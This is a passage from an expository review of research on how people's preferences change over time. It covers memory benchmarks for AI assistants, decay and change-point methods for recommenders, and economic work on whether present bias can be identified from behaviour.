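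These figures cover only 30 days. If 13% of a person's interests faded for good every month, fewer than a fifth would remain after a year, so many of the fades are probably temporary. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset also replaces individuals with synthetic users, each resampled from a pool of about ten people with similar interests. If one of the ten gives up running, the synthetic user's interest in running may only dip. The figures also count only sustained trajectories, which probably leaves out many interests that people tried and quickly dropped.

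A log also depends on what the app offered, as well as what the person wants. Suppose Maya plays half of what she is offered in each genre. In July the app shows her 80 crime episodes and 20 documentaries, and she plays 40 and 10. By October the company has bought more documentaries and the app shows her 50 of each, so she plays 25 of each. Crime has fallen from 80% of her viewing to 50%, but her taste hasn't changed.

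Dividing plays by offers solves the problem in this example, as long as the log includes what she skipped. It doesn't help if the new documentaries are better than the old ones, or if the app moves them to the top of the screen.

Recommenders make the problem worse because they base their offers on past choices. Suppose that Maya plays 50% of the crime episodes she is offered and 40% of the documentaries, and that each month the app matches its mix of offers to what she played the month before. If it starts with an even mix, crime makes up 56% of her viewing in the first month, 79% in the sixth and 94% in the twelfth. The log seems to show that she increasingly prefers crime episodes, but her slight preference for them hasn't changed. The company could discover this by choosing a small share of its offers at random, because she would still play 50% of the crime episodes and 40% of the documentaries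 in that share. The many reinforced interests in *PersonaMem-v3* may likewise be partly due to feeds that repeat what worked before.

Longer records have the same weakness. *HORIZON* (Goel, Chitale and colleagues) reorganizes Amazon reviews from 54 million users and 35 million items into a benchmark for predicting behavior over long periods. Reviews show what people bought and chose to write about, but not what they saw and passed over. Purchases can also change without any change in tastes, as when someone buys a stroller and, years later, a school bag because their child is older.

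### Patience over the years

People's patience can change as well as their tastes, though many models treat patience as a fixed trait. Over the four weeks of Halevy's experiment, just over half of the students changed the amount they would need to wait a week instead of taking $100 immediately, though some may have changed it by only a dollar.

*Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) covers a much longer period, using an Italian household survey that asked about patience before and after an earthquake in 2009. People interviewed within weeks of the earthquake reported less patience than people interviewed earlier that year. The affected group still reported low patience in 2011 and 2013, and again in 2020, though by then the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. A comparison with households elsewhere showed the same pattern, which makes a regional economic slump an unlikely cause.

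The survey asked people about waiting for money, and someone with a damaged house has good reason to want money soon. Their answers could reflect a change in circumstances, as with the students who were short of cash. But four years is a long time for an urgent need to last, so a lasting change in patience seems plausible.

Other changes are slower and come with age. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI affects preferences, cites long-term studies in which adults' personalities change in ways consistent with growing self-control and more concern for the long term. An assistant that learned how impatient someone was at 20 may therefore have the wrong discount function for them at 40. The HorizonBench panel includes four items on risk and novelty, but Li and colleagues don't separately report how stable those answers were.

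### Can people predict how they will change?

Experiments by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson suggest that people underestimate how much their preferences will change, so a system can't simply ask them. According to The Scientist's *Metamorphosis Complete*, thousands of volunteers of all ages believed that they had changed a lot in the past but would change little in the future, which the psychologists called the "end of history illusion". In one experiment, described by SciTechDaily, people offered 61% more to see their current favorite band in ten years' time than people ten years older would pay to see the band they had loved a decade earlier.

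The experiments compared one group's predictions with another group's memories. People who exaggerate how much they have changed would produce the same gap, even if their predictions were accurate. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) therefore followed the same people over time, surveying 155 college students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. Participants rated their personality and values, predicted their later answers, and at the end recalled their earlier ones.

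On average, people predicted 0.72 standard deviations less change than they later reported. They also remembered 0.51 standard deviations less change than had occurred. The gap between prediction and memory, which the original experiments had measured, was only 0.18. So people seem to underestimate both future and past change.

The method may explain part of this. Day-to-day variation in someone's answers adds to their measured change but not to their predicted change, because they give the prediction and the current rating in the same sitting. The pattern was missing for only one measure, the longer and more reliable of the two personality tests.

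A small predicted change can also be a sensible forecast. Suppose Maya rates documentaries 5 out of 7 and thinks she is equally likely to rate them 3 or 7 next year. Her best single guess is 5, so she predicts no change, although she is certain her rating will move by two points. Li and colleagues propose a test for projection bias, a tendency to expect future tastes to resemble current ones too closely. Members of their panel forecast their ratings for every later survey, and if they have this bias, their forecasts should be flatter than their later ratings. For the same reason as in Maya's case, flat forecasts alone wouldn't show that people think they will stay the same. Li and colleagues released the forecasts but didn't report how accurate they were.

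Neither objection explains why people were too optimistic about the direction of change. In the year-long study, half the students declined on personality traits that most people want more of, by an average of 12 points on a 100-point scale. They had predicted an improvement of almost 4 points. The other half improved by 13 points, having predicted almost 8. If tastes work the same way, Maya will foresee becoming more disciplined but not losing interest in her certificate. But the study covered traits and values and left out ordinary preferences, because a change in those has no obvious better or worse direction.

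The bias may be specific to how people see themselves. The title of a 2016 paper by Renoult, Kopp and colleagues, *You'll change more than I will*, suggests this, and the psychologist Leaf Van Boven told SciTechDaily that people don't hold this belief about others. NHH's *Does Self-Projection Have a Dominant Temporal Direction?* (2026) reports on 12 studies of more than 11,000 people in nine countries, who felt more similar to their future selves than to equally distant past ones. That feeling was associated with expecting less change.

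### Can an assistant notice the change?

People can't reliably announce changes in their preferences beforehand, so an assistant would have to notice them. HorizonBench tests this with 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Its software first sets what a user prefers and which life event will change it. Language models then write the conversations, including one in which the user mentions the event but not the new preference. The model under test chooses among five replies, one of which fits the user's current preference. If that preference has changed, another reply usually fits the old one.

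In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup asks for stories and calming images. In the autumn her restaurant has a fire, she wins a heritage award, and her simulated preference switches to step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The correct reply is a three-step plan, since a vivid story would fit her outdated preference.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score, 52.8%. Little of the benchmark's difficulty comes from change itself, since the 25 models on average correctly answered 25.1% of questions about changed preferences and only 27.9% of those about unchanged ones. Outdated replies made up 29.2% of their errors on changed preferences, slightly more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Almost all of this excess comes from the histories written by OpenAI's o3, which account for less than a quarter of the questions.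 Outdated replies made up 38.2% of errors on those histories, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% on the histories written by the other two language models.

To find out why models miss a change, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and removed every past conversation that wasn't relevant. They then added one sentence in which the user says that their preference changed after the event, and what it is now. They ran this test on two newer models:

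| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant material didn't help, so the models weren't failing just because the evidence was hard to find. They had trouble inferring the new preference from the event, and with the added sentence they no longer had to. The effect is clearer for GPT-6 Astra, which gained 17 points from a sentence that implied the new preference without naming it, and nothing from an irrelevant remark about clearing out an inbox. Gemini 4 Argon gained 7 points from the hint and 5 from the irrelevant remark, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra still missed half of the questions after the user had stated the answer, so it must have had other difficulties.

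Searching the history for relevant passages doesn't solve this. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than a random draw would. Keyword search misses the conversation when it shares few words with the question, as when a person talked about a fire and the later question is about confidence.

The scores depend partly on how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if five models all missed it without the history, and just 9.4% of candidates passed. This filter favors questions whose correct answer looks unlikely, which helps explain why ten of the 25 models did worse than guessing. When only three of the five models had to miss a question, average accuracy rose by about 12 points and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. Outdated replies still made up 54.3% of errors on that easier set.

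The simulated users are a bigger limitation. Li and colleagues showed three annotators a user's old preference and what the user had said about the event, then asked them to pick the new preference from five options. At least two of the three chose the intended one in 52 of 60 cases. This shows that the changes make sense as stories, but real people may not change the same way. In the human panel, more than four-fifths of events produced no change of the size Li and colleagues were looking for, whereas 59% of HorizonBench's questions involve a changed preference. An assistant that kept to the old preference until it had better evidence would lose points on the benchmark but might still serve most people well.

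Models also rely on outdated preferences in other benchmarks. *PersonaMem-v3* tests whether a model drops a short-term interest once it has expired. Working from a continually updated written summary of the user, GPT-5.5 scored about 80% and relied on an outdated preference in 26% of its answers. With a memory system that retrieves stored facts, it scored 57% and relied on an outdated preference in 51%. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel for 56 simulated users, whose preferences appear, disappear or change between tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on about 46% of attempts with the full history, although failures there can also come from poor tool use.

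### Real users of assistants

Two studies have followed real people's use of assistants, and they seem to disagree. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analyzed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, excluding anyone active in the previous three months so that most histories would start near the person's first use. Over those six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of all conversations on the service. Most of the overall trend came from new users who behaved differently from the start. Individual users barely changed. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, about a third of the change in the whole population, and the range of tasks they brought narrowed by 10–30%.

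A developer who looked only at the totals would have mistaken what was mostly turnover for drift. *Constructive Alignment* describes a similar process in whole societies, citing Ronald Inglehart's argument that values shift as new generations replace older ones. An average can also hide change. In Molouki and colleagues' data, some students' improvements nearly cancelled out other students' declines. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that their users may also have changed in different directions, and they measured what people asked for, which is only loosely related to what people prefer. For example, someone can keep asking for help with emails but start to want shorter ones.

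In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found much more change. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had been active for almost two years on average, and used GPT-4o to label the topics. An index of the variety in each person's topics rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the index uses natural logarithms, that is like going from about three equally common topics to between five and six. The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%.

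These increases began around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which added voice and made conversation more natural. The share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language, such as expressions of feeling, also rose from about 30% to 60%, while the participants' share stayed between 20% and 30%. As with Maya's documentaries, the product changed at the same time as the behavior, so we can't tell from the log how much people's preferences drifted. People also tend to cover more topics simply because they use an assistant more. Karnam and colleagues recruited only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT and lost interest.

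Experiments can separate these causes because researchers decide who uses what. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice right after the conversation, so the effect might have been brief. To look for lasting change, the researchers worked with OpenAI on a month-long study that randomly assigned people to daily conversations about personal matters, impersonal matters, or anything they liked.

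## How much should old behavior count against new?

If Maya's taste in videos did change in August, most of her record describes what she used to like. A system that gives all of it equal weight will keep offering her crime series well into the autumn, while one that learns only from the past week will overreact to a cold or a bad mood. Engineers have several methods for balancing these errors, and mostly judge them by how well the system predicts what a person does next, which is a narrower question than what the system should do for that person.

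### Windows and decay

The simplest method is a sliding window, which counts all choices from, say, the last 90 days equally and ignores the rest. Exponential decay instead reduces the weight of old choices gradually. With a daily factor γ, a choice made n days ago has a weight of γⁿ. This is the formula for exponential discounting applied to the past, with γ chosen by the developer rather than by Maya.

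The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a factor of 0.99 gives an effective window of about 100 days and a factor of 0.9 gives one of about ten. The most recent 30 days hold a share of 1 − γ³⁰. Thirty days after Maya changes jobs, only about 26% of the weight lies on her new life if γ is 0.99, compared with about 96% if it is 0.9. (This assumes a long earlier record. If hers begins in January, the first figure is 29%.)

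Suppose Maya chooses once each evening between a crime episode and a documentary, and picks the documentary 20% of the time before August and 80% afterwards.

| Method | Weight on her new life after 30 days | Days until documentaries take the lead | Standard error once her taste has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day window | 33% | 45 | 4 points |
| 30-day window | 100% | 15 | 7 points |
| Decay of 0.99 | 26% | 69 | 3 points |
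| Decay of 0.9 | 96% | 7 | 9 points |

With a decay of 0.99, the model's estimate after 30 days is that she picks documentaries 36% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit would give crime a reward advantage of 0.59, although she now prefers documentaries four times out of five. A decay of 0.9 raises the estimate to 77%, but that estimate depends on about ten days of data, and last night's choice alone carries a tenth of the weight. The problem is worse for her Sunday plans because she makes only about two of those choices a week, so at 0.9 they have a combined weight of fewer than three choices.

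The right factor depends on how fast the person is changing. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) derive a guarantee for preference learning under drift using γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is the total distance the preferences have moved, d is the number of features the model uses to describe a reply, and T is the number of time steps. If the preferences move four times as far, the effective window halves. The developer has to know B in advance, but B is much of what they want to find out. Under drift, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are fixed.

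### Looking for the date of the change

Change-point detection avoids forgetting at a constant rate. The system keeps old data at full weight until recent choices become too surprising, then discards or discounts the data from before the change.

For Maya, the system could keep a counter that goes up by one for each documentary and down by one for each crime episode, but never below zero. When the counter reaches four, the system treats her taste as having changed. After a real change like the one in August, the counter takes about six evenings on average to reach four. If her taste stays the same, chance alone sets off a false alarm about once every 560 evenings. But a week of documentaries while she has a cold would set off a false alarm on the fourth evening. Raising the threshold to eight would usually prevent that alarm, but would delay the response to a real change to about 13 evenings.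 The counter can't distinguish a cold from a new taste during the first week, because both produce the same choices.

Even a correctly dated change may affect only some preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of someone who starts to want longer answers but still wants accurate ones. If the system discarded all the old data, it would have to relearn that accuracy matters. The paper's method therefore raises the model's uncertainty only for the kinds of reply where its predictions were surprisingly wrong, and then tries alternatives for those kinds.

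They tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people gave to replies from 21 language models, after inverting the ratings of half the users to simulate a change. PEARL earned an average reward of 0.641, compared with 0.601 for a model that kept learning but never tried alternatives. The best sliding window earned 0.560, barely more than choosing at random (0.542). With stable preferences, PEARL had no advantage (0.681 against 0.684). The result is good evidence against forgetting old behavior indiscriminately, but weaker evidence about partial change, because inverting a person's ratings reverses everything they liked, presumably including accuracy.

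### Separating lasting tastes from passing ones

The idea that a system should keep old data and model the change goes back to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) used more than 100 million dated ratings from about half a million customers. Koren tried reducing the weight of older ratings exponentially, at many different rates. Predictions improved as the decay got weaker and were best with no decay, even though customers' tastes changed.

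This is because an old rating contains more than one kind of information. If Maya gave two thrillers five stars in the same week in 2003, her ratings are poor evidence of what she wants now, but they are still evidence that the two films appeal to the same people. A recommender uses such links when making recommendations to everyone. In one of his models, Koren let an old rating's influence on the current prediction fade at a rate learned for each person, but still counted errors on old and new ratings equally during training.

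His main model is a form of matrix factorization, which describes each film and each person by a list of numbers, such as how serious a film is and how much the person likes serious films. The predicted rating is an average, adjusted for how generous the person is and how popular the film is, plus a term for how well the two lists match. Koren made the personal numbers depend on the date. Each one became the sum of three parts:

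taste on day t = stable part + slow trend + part for that day only

If Maya rates everything harshly one evening, the last part can account for it without changing the estimate of her lasting taste. This part may also reflect another household member using the account.

With 200 numbers per list, adding time reduced the typical error from 0.8911 stars to 0.8799. The previous major improvement to the method had reduced it by less, from 0.9009 to 0.8911. Short-lived effects mattered more than slow drift. In a simpler model without the matching term, including a slow trend in each person's generosity reduced the error by 0.004, and allowing for individual days reduced it by a further 0.013. In this data, a system that treated every recent departure from old behavior as drift would often have been wrong.

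### Dated statements

Unlike Netflix, an assistant can learn from what people tell it. It can store what they say as dated facts instead of blending it into a score. *SodaMem* (2026) records when the person mentioned each fact, when it happened and the period for which it holds. It also marks each fact as active, superseded or invalid. When a new fact conflicts with an old one, the system ends the old fact's period but keeps the fact in the history.

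Replacing old values with new ones works well when the two explicitly conflict. According to *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), ordinary retrieval gave outdated values 15–40% of the time on four benchmarks where facts changed. A fixed rule that retires a value when a new one contradicts it reduced that rate to about zero.

People often make their earlier statements outdated without directly contradicting them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who enjoys cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop suggesting bike routes. The best model tested in May 2026 handled 55.2% of such questions correctly. Models often found the new information but failed to act on it, or accepted a question that assumed the old situation still held.

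Marking the user's love of cycling as superseded would be a different mistake, because a broken leg heals and the user may well want to ride again in spring. The assistant should suspend the plan to cycle but keep the preference, and the date of a remark doesn't determine which of the two it affects.

### How the newer methods did

Son and colleagues have since applied decay to language models by multiplying each comparison's contribution to direct preference optimization by γ raised to its age. In one experiment they spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps. One automated scorer picked the better reply before a certain step, a second scorer picked it afterwards, and the test used the second scorer's preferences. When the change came late and the scorers disagreed on most pairs, the decayed version was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one, which had mostly learned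 the old preferences. When the scorers disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, the two versions did about equally well on this dataset.

In a second experiment, survey answers shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The ordinary method was about 55% accurate and the decayed one more than 60%. Adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference, possibly because the date used in the test never appeared in training. These gains may be hard to reproduce with real users. In a third set of experiments, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, and a developer working with Maya's record wouldn't have that date.

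In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) let the model learn what to keep. Their system stores a summary of the user in a fixed amount of memory. When a new batch of interactions arrives, a trained network combines the batch with the summary and produces a small set of adjustments to a language model. They tested this on histories of simulated users who liked or disliked four film genres. A second batch of ratings reversed some of those preferences, confirmed others and left out the rest.

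| Accuracy after the second batch | Reversed preferences | Preferences left out of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| WASP, updated | 100% | 99.7% |
| A rival that summarizes each batch separately, then merges | 32.9% | 89.8% |
| The full history in the prompt | 50.3% | 55.2% |
| WASP, without updating | 1.0% | 99.3% |

A developer would want the system to do the same for Maya, adopting her new taste in documentaries and leaving her other tastes unchanged. But the test was easy, because the simulated users stated their likes and dislikes outright and Xie and colleagues had trained WASP on 96,000 histories with the same structure.

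WASP's advantage was much smaller on real writing. At reproducing a person's next Amazon reviews, a method that doesn't carry a summary forward did about as well as WASP on two measures of similarity to the real text, but clearly worse on a third. At writing a researcher's next abstracts, putting the full history in the prompt clearly beat WASP on two of four similarity measures. A version of WASP that updated only after enough surprise had built up, much like Maya's counter, made about a third as many updates and was slightly less accurate.

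Xie and colleagues also measured how useful old writing is by giving an ordinary model one batch of a person's past writing and checking how well it predicted later text. For Amazon reviews, a person's oldest batch was about 36% as helpful as the most recent one. For abstracts, the model predicted slightly worse with the oldest batch than with no history, perhaps because researchers move on to new topics. So even for the same kind of task, no single decay rate would suit both reviews and abstracts.

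In *MEMOIR*, Bae (2026) tried to use the direction of change as well. The system summarizes each month of a shopper's Amazon history, estimates where their interests are heading and predicts the next month. On 99,355 users, it scored 0.0643 on a measure that rewards ranking the next purchase near the top of the list. UniSRec, a recommender with no model of drift, scored 0.0641. Removing the parts that track the direction of change made almost no difference, and not dividing the history into months lowered the score by only 1.6%.

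Bae also sorted users by how much their behavior changed. MEMOIR ranked purchases better than UniSRec for the quarter who changed most and the quarter who changed least, but did worse on all four measures for the half in between. This is hard to interpret because Bae's drift score rises whenever someone buys new items or shops in a different category. A person who buys a laptop in May and shoes in June appears to have changed a lot. If most of the drift a method models is ordinary shopping, modeling it can't help much.

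### When the latest data mislead

Some changes in preference are recurring. Suppose Maya watches Christmas films on most December evenings and almost never at other times. On December 1, the most useful data are from last December, but with a decay of 0.99 that whole month has less than 1% of the weight, so the system predicts almost no interest. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats steady drift, periodic variation and recurring conditions as separate cases, which differ in which old observations are still comparable to the present. Bae warns that MEMOIR's assumption of a consistent direction may hurt users with seasonal tastes. Koren looked for seasonal and weekly patterns and found none that improved predictions, but he was predicting how highly people rated films, and the season may have more effect on which films they choose.

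Relapses are more serious. Suppose Maya used to gamble online, stopped in March, and gambles every night for one week in October. With a decay of 0.9, that week has 52% of the weight, which is too much. The same decay also gives too little weight to her earlier habit, which has only about 0.2% after 60 days without gambling. The system then has almost no evidence that a casino advert is riskier for her than for anyone else.

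Decay also weakens commitments that people rarely mention. In January, Maya asks her assistant to keep Friday evenings free for visits to her grandmother. The assistant does, so she never repeats the request. After 210 days, a daily decay factor of 0.99 has reduced the request to 12% of its original weight, although nothing suggests she has changed her mind. The better the assistant follows the request, the less new evidence it receives that she still wants it to. A dated memory handles this better because a stored request stays active until something replaces it.

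The most recent conversations aren't always the relevant ones either. When Li and colleagues cut the HorizonBench histories to only the most recent turns, every model's accuracy fell.

### Predicting a choice and deciding whose choice counts

These experiments mostly score a method by how well it matches later choices or labels. Favoring recent data can be the best way to do well on such a test, but a good score doesn't show that Maya's latest preferences should decide what she gets. Researchers who choose this test have already assumed that they should. Son and colleagues openly write that "we determine" present preferences to be the most important. They also point out that their method could target another date, by discounting the data on both sides of it. The same mathematics would then recover what Maya wanted in March, so it gives no reason to favor what she wanted in October.

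Koren's predictions were best when ratings from years ago counted as much as new ones in training. Maya's old ratings can therefore be useful evidence, but it doesn't follow that what she wanted several years ago should count as much as what she wants now when choosing what she watches tonight.

The best decay rate also depends on things unrelated to authority. If Maya made ten choices an evening instead of one, the developer could use a shorter window, because fewer days would give a steady estimate. The window would then leave out her choices from two months ago, but she would have no new reason to disregard what she wanted then.

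There are serious arguments for favoring a user's present self, but they can't be based on accuracy scores. A developer who thinks predicting current choices is the right goal, because an assistant exists to serve its current user, also assumes that what Maya chooses is what she wants. If she relapses into gambling, her behavior last night may be the best predictor of her behavior tonight, and a system that predicts it perfectly could use the prediction either to show her a casino or to hide one.

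Which system looks better can depend on the choice of score. *PaperFlow* (2026) describes a research-paper recommender tested on simulated readers. Simpler versions, including one without a model of drift, did better on some measures of relevance based on fairly stable labels, but the full version best matched what the readers later selected. Reporting only one of these scores would favor either a reader's settled interests or their latest ones.

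Drift methods are still useful to someone who doesn't think the latest self's preferences should automatically prevail, because weighing the preferences of different selves requires a good estimate of each. That person could estimate Maya's preferences in March and October separately, using data from around each month, and then decide how much each should count. A single decay factor merges the estimation with that decision. At a daily factor of 0.99, a choice from 210 days ago has 12% of the weight of one made today. That may be a sensible weight for estimating what Maya likes now, but it is unlikely to also be how much her earlier preferences should count.

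## Can behavior show whether a reversal was weakness, a new taste or new information?

On Sunday Maya plans to study on Tuesday evening, but on Tuesday she watches a video instead. The log entry is the same whether she gave in to temptation, lost interest in the certificate, or came home too tired to take anything in. An assistant that knew the reason could respond sensibly, for example by dropping the study plans for good or moving them to a quieter evening.

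Economists call this a question of identification, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind could show which explanation is true. Measuring a rectangle's area many times gives a very precise figure for the area, but never the lengths of the sides. Attempts to measure present bias often run into the same problem.

Most logs record only what people did, so they omit the most useful data, the plans people abandoned. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) points out that this omission hides the defining feature of inconsistency. Economists have still looked for present bias in ordinary spending data by testing whether a present-biased shopper could have made the recorded purchases. *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2025) shows that the main such test accepts some purchases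 that no present-biased shopper would make. Even purchases that do fit present bias may have another explanation. Cosaert and Potoms, in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, can explain the spending of Spanish households by the pleasure of looking forward to things, without any inconsistency.

Maya's assistant can judge this better than her video app can, because it has her Sunday plans. She plans to study again the following Sunday, so a lasting change of taste is unlikely. It is harder to tell a new taste from new information, like the September news that her employer doesn't care about the certificate. The assistant would need to see a choice that the news doesn't affect, such as whether to study for a different certificate that her employer does value. If she plans to study for that one, she probably still has the same career goal, assuming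 the two courses appeal to her equally in other ways.

The remaining question is whether Maya gave in on Tuesday or reacted reasonably to something she learned or felt after Sunday.

### A consistent person who changes plans

In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack when choosing a week ahead. When the day came, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and only about 20% chose a healthy one. Far more people switched to an unhealthy snack than to a healthy one. Economists often cite this as a classic case of inconsistency.

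Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, argue that such conclusions need stronger assumptions than researchers had realized. An earlier working paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2021), describes how people with no present bias could have made the same choices. Suppose that on any day a person has a 20% chance of feeling gorged, in which case the unhealthy snack is worth 5 less to them than the healthy one. Otherwise, it is worth 1 more. A week ahead, not knowing how they will feel, they value the unhealthy snack at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 relative to the healthy one. It is sensible for them to choose the healthy snack in advance and, four times out of five, to switch on the day.

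To match the experiment, suppose that 37.5% of people don't know in advance how they will feel and the other 62.5% do. A week ahead, everyone in the first group and a fifth of the second choose the healthy snack, which is 50% of all people. On the day, everyone knows how they feel and 20% choose the healthy snack. So 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way.

This works because the advance choice depends on how much better one snack would be in each case, while the choice on the day depends only on which snack is better then. Maya's record could have the same explanation. Suppose that on seven evenings in ten she is tired and a video is better by 1, and that on the other three she can concentrate and studying is better by 3. On Sunday she can't tell which kind of evening Tuesday will be, so studying is better by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 on average. She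 therefore plans to study, then watches a video 70% of the time, without making a mistake on either day.

Strack and Taubinsky prove a general version. They assume that a researcher knows how a person ranks the options in advance and exactly how often the person holds each possible ranking on the day. They also assume that the options lie along a line, such as hours of study, and that the person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. Any choice between two options meets this condition. The researcher can then rule out consistency only by finding two options that the person ranks one way in advance and always the opposite way on the day. If Maya studied on even a few Tuesdays, a consistent person could have produced her record. Strack and Taubinsky knew of no experiment that had found such a complete reversal. When the options don't lie along a line, as with a menu of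 different foods, other patterns can also rule out consistency, but it is almost as hard to rule out.

Some of the explanations that the theorem allows are far-fetched. If studying is better on a share p of evenings and video is better on the rest, planning to study makes sense only if studying's average advantage on its evenings is more than (1 − p)/p times video's average advantage on the others. For Maya that ratio is about 2.3, and it is easy to believe that studying's advantage is that much larger. If she studied on only one evening in a hundred, the ratio would be 99, and weakness would be a much more natural explanation, even though her choices couldn't prove it. Strack and Taubinsky also doubt it is a coincidence that the reversals in most experiments favor immediate gratification.

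Maya could also be making a forecasting mistake. If she overestimates every Sunday how much energy she will have, she will make and drop the same plans without any present bias. Such optimism counts as a departure from consistency in the theorem, so comparing plans with later choices can't reliably detect it either.

### One set of choices, many values of beta

Estimates of beta, the extra discount on everything that isn't immediate, depend even more on what researchers assume. In an example in the working paper, a person must split a fixed amount of work between an early and a late session. In advance, they choose an equal split. When the early session arrives, they can choose again, and they do 45% of the work in it on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. (These averages roughly match the experiment on effort by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger.) The effort cost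 of each session is the share of work done in it, squared or cubed, multiplied by how hard work is that day.

Researchers usually assume that the difficulty of the two sessions varies independently with the same distribution, and that the person learns both difficulties when the early session arrives. If costs are squared, beta is then the typical ratio of early to late work, 45/55 or 0.82. If they are cubed, it is the square of that ratio, 0.67. But Strack and Taubinsky list other assumptions that fit the choices exactly as well:

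| What the person learns between the two choices | Beta if costs are squared | Beta if costs are cubed |
|---|---|---|
| How hard both sessions are (the usual assumption) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How hard the early session is | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard the late session is | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard the early session is, when difficulty tends to grow more extreme by the late one | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How hard the early session is, when difficulty tends to become more moderate by the late one | 0.56 | 0.15 |

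A person with a beta of 0.15 weights later effort less than a sixth as much as effort now, while a person with a beta of 8.17 weights it about eight times as much.

The second and third rows differ because a few very hard days raise the average difficulty, so a typical day is easier than average. If the person learns only about the late session, it will usually look easier than they had allowed for. They will postpone some work for that reason, and a slight present bias explains the rest. If they learn only about the early session, it will usually look easier than expected, and a consistent person would do more than half the work in it. Someone who does less than half must have a strong present bias.

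For the real experiment, Strack and Taubinsky used a model in which the person's costs can change in either session. Any beta from 0.66 to 1.12 fit the data, even after they removed the most extreme 20% of the individual estimates.

A researcher could avoid the problem by assuming that nothing relevant changes between the two choices. Differences in how people revised their plans would then come only from their time preferences, and each person would revise in the same way every time. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger ran their study of food choices twice with the same people. The correlation between a person's tendency to switch to unhealthier food in the two runs was only 0.2 to 0.33, so lasting differences between people explained 4–11% of the variation. In the effort experiment, such differences explained at most 2%. People's circumstances and moods therefore seem to matter a lot. These results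 don't imply that present bias is small, because if everyone had a beta of 0.8, differences in beta would explain none of the variation.

### Waiting until the deadline

An assistant also sees when Maya pays bills, files forms and answers invitations. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, proved that nothing about present bias can be inferred from such timing alone, so a habit of doing these things at the last minute isn't by itself evidence of it.

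For example, Maya has to register for her exam today or tomorrow. The hassle each day is either 2 or 6, with equal chances, and she finds out which only on that day, so the expected hassle of waiting is 4. With a beta of 1, she registers today if the hassle is 2, which happens half the time. With a beta of 0.7, tomorrow's hassle counts as 2.8, so she does the same. With a beta of 0.4, it counts as 1.6, so she always waits. But if the hassle on an easy day were 1 instead of 2, tomorrow's would count as 1.4, and she would again register today half the time. The assistant can see when she registers but not how much hassle it is for her, so all three values of beta are consistent with her registering today half the time.

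Heidhues and Strack's general result assumes that the costs and benefits of doing the task follow the same distribution every day. Whatever a person's beta and delta (their ordinary discount factor), the chance that they do the task on a given day, if they haven't done it already, never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely, any record in which this chance never falls fits every combination of beta and delta. This holds for people who fully foresee their bias and for those who don't foresee it at all.

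One of their examples is a parking fine due within 30 days. A consistent person and a person with a beta of 0.8 face slightly different distributions of hassle. Their chances of paying on each day never differ by more than half a percentage point, and on the last day both are just above 73%.

Researchers can still estimate beta by assuming a shape for the distribution of payoffs, but the assumption then determines the estimate. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with a beta of 1 whose payoffs were spread evenly over a range. They gave a hypothetical analyst unlimited data and the correct mean, standard deviation and delta. When the analyst assumed a normal distribution, the estimate of beta was 0.82. Three other common shapes gave 0.76, 0.63 and 0.56. The normal distribution fit so well that the analyst would have had no sign of the mistake. In another simulation, with a true beta of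 0.9, the estimates moved further from the true value as the number of days grew.

### Telling beta from delta

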